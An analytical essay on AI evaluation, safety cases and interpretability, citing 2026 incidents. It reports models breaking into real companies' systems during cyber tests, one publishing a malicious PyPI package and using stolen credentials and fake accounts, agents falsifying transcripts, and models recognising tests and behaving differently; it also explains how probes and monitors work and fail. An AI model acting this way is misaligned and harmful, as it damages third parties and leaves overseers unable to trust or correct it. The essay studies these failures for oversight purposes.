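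- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
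- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access enabled. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

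Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented the first three incidents. The companies could have checked every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs during the tests, and read the records more thoroughly afterwards. None of these precautions is new or specific to AI. Anthropic's staff found three incidents within a day of starting to look, so they were capable of taking these precautions but seem to have lacked a routine for doing so.

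Better tools would still have helped. The first search missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, far more than people could read. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

UK AISI had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given models internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating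 dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most testing only around 1 October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

The incidents also showed that Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly its models might behave. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now thought the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

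Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Aircraft software has failed in much the same way, meeting its requirements in every situation except one that nobody foresaw. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

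### Models that recognise tests

The drop from 80% to 30% may mean that the newer models are safer, or that they are better at noticing when they are in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

Software engineers rarely have to worry about a program detecting a test, because an ordinary program does so only if somebody writes it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. Language models learn to detect tests on their own, and this is becoming more common. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's account of UK AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let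 people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had affected an actual choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

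The size of that effect determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent tests and the model behaves well in all of them. By the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be about 0.3%. Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Only 40 runs then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing:

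```
No runs recognised as tests:     3 / 1,000 = 0.3%
960 runs recognised as tests:    3 / 40    = 7.5%
```

The plausible rate of bad behaviour in real use is now 7.5%, 25 times higher than the earlier 0.3%, although the test results are identical. Testers would need 25,000 clean runs to bring it back to 0.3%. The 7.5% figure is the worst case, because a model may not change its behaviour when it detects signs of a test. Until somebody measures this effect, the right figure could be anywhere between 0.3% and 7.5%.

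Bad results remain more informative than good ones when a model may think it is being tested. The model's defenders can argue that a harmful action doesn't count because the model might have held back if it had thought the situation was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against accepting that excuse. In the paper's simulated versions of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

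It matters less if a model recognizes that it is being tested when the test measures ability, as the virology tasks do, because a model can't score 0.87 without being able to do most of the work. A low score could still mean that the model deliberately underperformed, though Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no cases of this in Mythos 5.1.

### Releases that changed because of a result

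There is good evidence that evaluations have affected launches, although it comes mostly from the companies themselves. Besides the safeguards that three developers added in 2025, Anthropic's releases in 2026 provide several examples:

| Model | What the company found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, February | Early signs of very strong abilities | Reviewed the model for 24 hours before staff used it widely |
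| Mythos Preview, April | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Gave access only to selected partners |
| Mythos 5, June | Powerful abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity | Released a safeguarded version to the public and a less restricted one to trusted partners |
| Mythos 5.1, September | It might help someone make a known weapon | Kept the existing biology safeguards |

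The April decision is the most important because Anthropic gave up a general launch of Mythos Preview. The public waited about two months for a comparable model, until Anthropic released its successor with safeguards. This contradicts the prediction that no company would delay a launch by months over a test result unless a government insisted. A general launch would have made attacks easier almost immediately, and people could have traced the damage to Anthropic, so the company may have expected to bear more of the consequences than the prediction assumed.

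But Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety framework had not required the decision. The test result changed the release because the company's leaders chose to act on it, and they could choose differently next time, especially if a rival had launched something similar. Cedar's developers, by contrast, have a standing rule against releasing a version whose proofs are out of date.

The July incidents had less effect on releases. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of them, but it still released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September.

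### The other predictions

Companies use evaluations less when they cost more, roughly as expected. Anthropic runs automated tests on several versions of a model during training, but may skip trials with human volunteers for models that are not its most advanced. It considers these trials unlikely to change its conclusions about such models, which is probably right when a stronger model has already been through them.

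The prediction about fitting tests into daily work also holds, at least at Anthropic. Human studies of Mythos Preview took too long to run on the finished model, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version and relied on automatic tests to show that the two versions had similar abilities. This is a sensible compromise, but it could miss a skill that the model gained late in training and that the automatic tests didn't measure.

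The skills prediction needs a qualification. Companies did not blame a staff shortage when they explained missing reports or failed tests. But two well-funded AI companies and a government institute failed to contain their cybersecurity tests, so an organization whose staff can write a difficult test may still be unable to run it safely.

As predicted, companies set limits for specific dangers rather than for unsafe behaviour in general, and they rely on tests that nobody has shown to predict real harm. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work in a laboratory. It also says that building behavioural tests that represent how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem.

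## Safety cases at AI companies

An evaluation produces a score, but the developer still has to explain why that score means a model is safe enough to release. In a safety case, the developer writes out this explanation so that others can check it for mistakes. AI companies have put much less work into safety cases than into testing. Anthropic has published long risk reports that contain most parts of a safety case but set no maximum acceptable risk.

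### A small example

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and is worried about one danger, that it might help an untrained person make a known pathogen. The top claim of its safety case is that the release will not significantly raise the chance of this. Four sub-claims support it, here with invented evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. An untrained person would get stuck without expert help | Interviews with virologists |
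| 2. The chatbot can't give that help | It solves 15% of a set of laboratory problems, and experts solve 60% |
| 3. The score reflects everything the chatbot can do | Testers removed its training to refuse, gave it tools and tried many prompts |
| 4. It won't become much more capable after release | The testers' limits allow for a year of better tools and prompts |

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an allowance for improvements, like the one in sub-claim 4. Once improvements exceed it, the developer has to write a new safety case.

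Sub-claim 3 is the most likely to be false. The testers know only that they couldn't get more out of the chatbot. A user might find a better prompt, or the chatbot might have underperformed on purpose. If there is a 10% chance that sub-claim 3 is false, the company can't be more than 90% confident in the whole argument, however good the evidence for the other sub-claims. The top claim might still be true, perhaps because very few people want to make a pathogen, but the company would have to argue for that separately.

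This kind of argument works only while the model is too weak to do the harm. After that, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue either that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has already reached this point in biology, where its argument for releasing Mythos 5.1 depends on safeguards.

### From sketches to risk reports

Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases in 2024, and researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere wrote others, including one for a model too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks. The sketches were examples of what a safety case might look like, and none was a claim that a particular model was safe.

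Anthropic's first attempt at a full case for a real model came in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that the company had never prepared a complete one before and knew of none from another developer. The pilot dealt with sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. It made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

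- The model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The first claim would not have held for long. By August 2026, Claude agents could spend 11 days proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A safety case that relies on what a model can't do may need replacing within a year, and the replacement arguments are harder to make.

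Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because it describes the level of risk without claiming to meet a limit set in advance. A safety case has to show that the risk is within such a limit, so it can fail. If a company's limit is 1% and it can only show that the risk is below 3%, it has no safety case for release. In a risk report, the company would state that the risk is below 3% and could proceed. But people writing a risk report have less reason to make the model look safe than people writing a safety case.

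Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes one of these reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic recommends that all leading developers be required to make a strong argument for safety, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself if its competitors do not.

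Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models has gone up. It was very low in the pilot. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. In August the rating became "low". These ratings are hard to interpret without probabilities. Until 25 June, the system card for Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text, and few readers could have guessed from the evidence which was the mistake. Anthropic then corrected the summary to "very low".

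### The assumption behind the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. Its argument about misalignment divides the main risk into three kinds and breaks each one down in the same way:

```
Risk = chance that the misalignment exists
       × harm if it does
       × share of that harm nobody prevents
```

The ratings are roughly these:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
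|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

Many of these ratings assume that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's checks without leaving signs. If that is right, the lack of signs is good evidence that nothing is seriously wrong. Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong.

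A shared assumption can make a safety case much weaker than it looks. Suppose three arguments for safety each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that all three arguments fail if the model can hide what it is doing, and that there is a 2% chance it can. The chance that all three are wrong is then about 1 in 50, or 160 times higher.

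Anthropic's evidence for the assumption is that its models do badly when testers ask them to reason or act in secret. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. The assumption may still be true, because silently suspecting a test is far easier than silently planning sabotage. But the model's written reasoning does leave out some things that its developers would want to know.

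The argument also depends on Anthropic's staff noticing any signs that appear. Mowshowitz doubts that they would, because they missed the break-ins during cybersecurity tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that an incident in April had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic may watch its internal agents more closely than it watched those tests.

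Another assumption had already proved false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months. In August, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The Nimrod's safety case contained a similar mistake about fire suppression. The danger may have been slight, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but a reader of the February report could not have found the gap by checking the report's logic.

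### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of making what he called high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built and used AI that beats top human experts at virtually all remote work. He also expected that no company would hold back on its own just because it lacked such a safety case.

Greenblatt defined high assurance as a clear, checkable argument that a company's AI would have less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. He chose this figure as his guess at a risk that would be roughly acceptable if nobody faced outside pressure to hurry.

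One obstacle is theft. A company would have to protect its model from the most capable governments' highest-priority hacking operations, and Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, at least without severely reducing its productivity.

The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt imagined that research went unusually well, which he thought about 15% likely, and that the evidence brought the chance of scheming down to 3%. The remaining gap would be:

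```
3% ÷ 0.25% = 12
```

Greenblatt estimates that the company would need further evidence or safeguards strong enough to cut the risk from scheming by a factor of about 13. Scheming would then still take up the whole 0.25%, leaving no room for any other danger. If theft used up 0.1 percentage points, the risk from scheming would have to fall twentyfold, to 0.15%. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not achieve even a tenfold cut through safeguards and stay competitive.

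AI could do some of the safety research. Under assumptions Greenblatt considered optimistic, it might add the equivalent of six years of work to the four. But five of those six years would come from systems capable enough to need strong safety cases of their own.

Greenblatt expected competition to keep any company from stopping. A company might have to wait many years for a good enough argument, and by then it would have fallen far behind. He also thought that a company more responsible than its rivals should often keep going, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from its rivals' models. He made an exception for clear evidence of danger, such as a model caught trying to escape.

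### Whether weaker cases are worth writing

Some of Greenblatt's critics reply that if companies could not release a model without a convincing argument that it was safe, they would have a strong reason to fund the research needed to make that argument. Making easy safety cases for today's models could also establish the habit before harder ones are needed.

Anthropic's pilot gives this reply some support, although no rule yet required the company to produce it. Bowman and colleagues report that writing it and responding to reviewers led them to revise their account of how sabotage might happen. The process also supported changes to training that were intended to make the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it was doing. Anthropic might have made these changes anyway, but this is the sort of effect the critics predicted.

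Another reply is that a case can be useful without reaching 0.25%. The required reduction depends heavily on the limit and on how likely scheming is to begin with:

| Highest acceptable risk | If the chance of scheming is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 12-fold | 80-fold |
| 1% | 3-fold | 20-fold |
| 5% | None | 4-fold |

Greenblatt agrees that a case for 5% is more achievable, though he thinks it would still require very strong security. He doubts such a case would change much. If a company will proceed regardless, he would rather its researchers look for evidence of danger than practise arguing that the model is safe.

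A small survey asked researchers whether AI governance should focus on safety cases, and also included views that others had already published. One anonymous expert said probably yes. Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first papers on AI safety cases, preferred risk reports for the near future because they take less work and are more politically acceptable. Greenblatt also favoured risk reports, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris thought researchers put too much effort into methods that companies were unlikely to pay for. The survey included too few people to show how common each view is among experts.

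### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), three researchers at the University of York argue that AI safety cases have copied the form of older industries' safety cases but left out much of the substance. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, co-wrote a review of six British industries that early papers on AI safety cases cite as a precedent. The three researchers argue that this precedent is irrelevant if AI developers don't use those industries' methods.

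The paper's main criticism is that most sketches of AI safety cases start too late. They deal with the decision to release a finished model, which the developer calls safe because its tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in older industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. The paper gives the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout the design, not just because they pass tests at the end.

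The critics also find mistakes in the structure of the arguments. One sketch supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence, but with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The equivalent in the chatbot example would be giving the 15% score without sub-claim 3.

In the paper's example, the developer explains what it did about two dangers, deception and help with weapons, during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer might record that dangerous knowledge comes from the training data, that removing all of it is impossible, and that training the model to refuse reduces the risk without eliminating it. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further.

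The complaint about timing fits the pilot well. Anthropic (2025) focused on evidence up to 20 August, when people were already using Opus 4, and published the report ten weeks later. The complaint fits the 2026 reports less well, because they come out repeatedly, cover some models used only internally, and describe mistakes in training. Still, they mostly assess models that already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* supports the York researchers on another point. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in internal use after the first tests, so an argument that ended with those tests would not have covered it.

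Some AI safety researchers think that aircraft and reactors are the wrong precedents for AI. Engineers understand the parts of even a complicated aircraft better than they understand the workings of a language model. A language model might also change its behavior to pass a safety test, and some of its users will try to misuse it. These differences are a good reason to doubt that older safety methods will be enough, but they don't justify starting late, because a developer that suspects its model of unsafe behavior that tests don't reveal has even more need for a record of how it trained that model.

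The York paper's example shows where evidence about deception should go in a safety case, but not how to get evidence strong enough for a system more capable than any human expert. The paper therefore doesn't close the gap that worries Greenblatt.

### How the predictions did

The history of software safety practices suggested that no company would write a complete new safety case for every major model, and so far none has. Anthropic issues full risk reports every few months. Between reports, it analyses a model only if the model raises significantly greater risks or is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Risk reports are therefore close to routine at this one company.

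As predicted, the reports cover specific harms. The August report deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats, given what had just happened.

The prediction that companies would rely on people from older industries for skills was wrong, since Anthropic's AI researchers wrote the pilot themselves. The skills shortage may have lowered quality instead, because the York researchers blame some of the faults they found on too little contact between the two fields.

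Reviewers object more to the reasoning than to the conclusions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted the pilot's rating but not every part of the argument. When it reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR found the survey evidence weak. It also noticed that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, which is the kind of gap a written argument is meant to expose.

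The prediction was that most companies would publish no safety case unless a law or customer required one. Anthropic is an exception, but it said in 2025 that it knew of no other full safety case, which fits the prediction for other companies. The prediction that regulators would reject almost no safety cases is untested, because Anthropic's own executives approve its reports.

None of these reports has clearly stopped a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, despite its higher risk rating. It doesn't plan to release Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model may be specialised for internal work, so the lack of a planned release is not good evidence that a safety argument blocked a launch.

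Greenblatt's forecast can't be scored yet either, because nobody has built the kind of AI it describes. In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. What has happened since January 2025 mostly fits his reasoning. The company that has written the most about its risks rates them in words rather than numbers, has not shown that they are below 0.25%, and says it can't promise more because of competition.

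### Missing money and missing knowledge

Some parts of a company's safety case are missing because they cost too much, and others because nobody knows how to produce them. A rough test is whether the company could produce the missing part within a year if it had ten times as many people working on it.

| What is missing | Would ten times the staff fix it? |
|---|---|
| A full, up-to-date case for each major release | Probably |
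| A case that starts before training | Probably, since other industries do it |
| Checks that every safeguard in the case is switched on | Yes |
| A strong argument that filters stop most misuse | Mostly, though attackers keep adapting |
| Protection from the most capable governments' hackers | Probably not within a year |
| Proof that a highly capable model isn't scheming | No, because the methods don't exist |
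| A trustworthy figure for the total risk | No |

Clymer's survey answers divide the same way. He thought that companies could already build thorough cases for current models, but that "publishing them is more work than it's worth". For extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI, he expected no high-assurance case for at least five years, because scientists don't agree on how to justify one and can't safely learn by trial and error.

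The first three rows involve ordinary problems of cost and incentives, like those that kept software companies from using methods they could have afforded. A law or a demanding customer could fix them. But if regulators required what the last two rows list today, a company could only stop or submit an incomplete argument that looked complete.

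## Interpretability at AI companies

The hardest claim to support with evidence in a safety case is that a capable model isn't scheming. Interpretability might one day provide that evidence by examining the model's internal activity. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies adopted some interpretability methods, but mostly partial ones, and two leading teams stopped making a full explanation of models their main aim.

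### Three ways to look inside a model

As a model processes each word, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record every number exactly, but the numbers come without labels.

Full reverse-engineering would label everything and explain how the parts work together. Single neurons, the network's smallest units, looked like a natural place to start, but one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept. With invented figures:

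```
activation ≈ 0.8 × "Golden Gate Bridge" + 0.3 × "fog" + error
```

Nobody has explained whatever is left in the error term, and it could contain the thing researchers are looking for.

A probe is much less ambitious. Researchers collect examples with and without one property, such as a harmful request, and use them to fit a weight for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

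```
activation:   0.2,   1.5,  −0.4
weights:      0.1,   2.0,  −1.0
score:        0.02 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.42
```

If the alarm level is 2, the probe flags this request. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but computing the sum is still trivial compared with the billions of calculations the model does for each word.

Newer tools translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version, which uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry real information. The researchers score the result like this:

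```
score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average)
```

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they failed to capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

| | Full reverse-engineering | Probe | Translation into text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | An account of the whole network | A score for one property | A description of one activation |
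| Do researchers have to know what to look for? | No | Yes | No |
| Cost | Unknown, since nobody has finished one for a large model | Almost nothing to run | High, because a copy of the model writes each description |
| Main weakness | Much of the network remains unexplained | Blind to everything else | Can invent details |

Explaining one word of the model's output with a 100-word description takes roughly 100 times as much computing as producing that word. A company can run a probe on everything, but would probably generate descriptions for only a selection.

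### What Amodei expected

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how companies test and release their most capable models. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on it becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years.

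Some results were encouraging. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. They could also trace a few of its steps. For example, when someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the idea of Dallas lead to Texas and then to Austin. In an exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

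But Amodei also thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, 30 million features were at most 3% of the total. Listing concepts is also only the first step in explaining how a model uses them.

### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including requests disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data.

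Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar requests well but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information about harmful intent.

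The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, for instance in how often they ended in brackets. A detector could therefore have told them apart by formatting alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results from simpler data checks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Smith and colleagues said their own experiment wasn't enough to justify a change of direction, but the run of poor results elsewhere was, so they gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

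By December 2025, Google DeepMind's whole interpretability team had changed its approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. It now picks a practical task, tries the simplest method first and develops something more complicated only if that fails. It also regrets spending much of 2024 reducing the error of its autoencoders without knowing how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to become useful.

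Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the team had gone too far. One argued that scientists seldom know in advance what a deep discovery will be good for, and that demanding results within ten years would have ruled out Newton's work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps. A third had been sceptical for years and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

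### What companies used before release

Google DeepMind's favourite example of the practical approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in those tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

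The best method needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment. Interfering with activations can have side effects, so the 8% isn't an exact measure of how the model would behave outside a test. Anthropic still released the model, even though the 8% showed that it couldn't take the 0% at face value.

Anthropic next used tools that translate a model's activations into text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the translated activations repeatedly contained the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Anthropic also used the tools on Claude Mythos Preview, and by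 Mythos 5.2 the company was reporting how often the model's awareness of a test seemed to affect its choices.

The tools can get details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, they might mention a king who doesn't appear in it, though the general theme is usually right. No one can look up what a model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as they should. They found fewer signs of suspicion in real conversations than in tests. In another check, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then fed the change back into the model. The model's rhyme changed about half the time.

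*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can report thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim. During an investigation, researchers can confirm each finding another way, as they did with the Russian answers, but there is no time for that when a monitor has to react within seconds.

### From explanation to monitoring

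On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like Google DeepMind's. It had spent the past year moving towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning now leaves out more of their thinking. The team had also been investigating incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, where it matters a lot what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

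Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This falls short of the 2027 target, though the deadline for Amodei's longer-term bet is 2030 at the earliest.

Probes are easier to use in live monitoring. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that combining them with a separate classifier, a model that judges whether text is harmful, can greatly reduce running costs and also make fewer errors. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that the probe and the classifier each catch 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent and the classifier checks only what the probe has flagged, the results are:

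| | Classifier checks everything | Probe first, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the classifier checks | 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 81 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 |

At one cent per check, the classifier costs about $100 instead of $10,000. The company misses nine more harmful conversations, but its staff read about 180 alarms instead of 10,000. In practice the probe and the classifier would often make the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less than this.

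OpenAI's handling of its worst incident shows less sign of interpretability. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company. Henry (2026) found in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own report uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI may use interpretability elsewhere, but in this case it had no evidence from the models' internals to check the transcripts against.

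### How close the parallel with formal methods is

Amazon's engineers also left most of their code without a full proof of correctness and relied on less laborious methods that caught many faults. In both software verification and interpretability, partial methods spread because they helped with work people were already doing and produced results without a full explanation of the system.

The reasons for giving up the complete version were different. Full proof worked but was expensive, as seL4 showed, so a company that declined it could compare a known price with the expected benefit. Amazon could still pay for full proof where a failure would be disastrous. Nobody has fully explained a large language model, so an AI company has no known price to consider and can't buy a full explanation even for its most dangerous model.

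Results that find nothing wrong also mean different things. If a model checker searches every state of a design and finds no violation, the design obeys the rule. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little", as Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and a tool that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The remaining chance depends on how many schemers the tool would catch:

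```
Catches 30%:   (20% × 70%) / (20% × 70% + 80%) ≈ 15%
Catches 95%:   (20% × 5%)  / (20% × 5%  + 80%) ≈ 1%
```

A company can't tell which line applies to it, because researchers can measure the catch rate only on models they deliberately made misaligned. A model that became misaligned on its own might look different inside.

Fully explaining a model may also be easier than these teams think. In his introduction to a September 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. After ordinary improvements to an image model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes people can now understand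 most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis.

If he is right, researchers may not need to untangle networks before studying them, which would remove a large part of the work. They would still have to explain how the neurons together produce a particular decision. Early practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

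### How the predictions did

As expected from the software record, companies study selected behaviours and have not fully explained any large model. Tools for monitoring and debugging did spread faster than attempts at full explanation. The prediction that companies would favour work that also improves their products is partly right. Fixing the Russian answers made Claude better for its users, but finding out what a model does when it doesn't suspect it is being tested mainly serves safety.

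The prediction that interpretability tools would find only known kinds of fault was too pessimistic. It was right about probes, but the translation tools led researchers to a training error that nobody had told them to look for. The tools still can't rule out other faults. Companies rarely publish how many people they have working on interpretability, so it is hard to say whether only the largest developers have sizeable teams.

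No known release decision has rested mainly on interpretability. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests, and the interpretability evidence about Sonnet 4.5 didn't stop its launch. So Anthropic uses interpretability almost routinely to check major models, but the results aren't binding.

No law has required AI companies to use interpretability, so the effect of such a requirement is untested. Amodei argued in 2025 that a mandate made no sense yet because nobody could say what it should require companies to do. A company could satisfy a law that required only "interpretability" by training a single probe. The same problem arose when a safety standard recommended "formal methods" without saying which.

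## Voluntary promises, laws and outside reviewers

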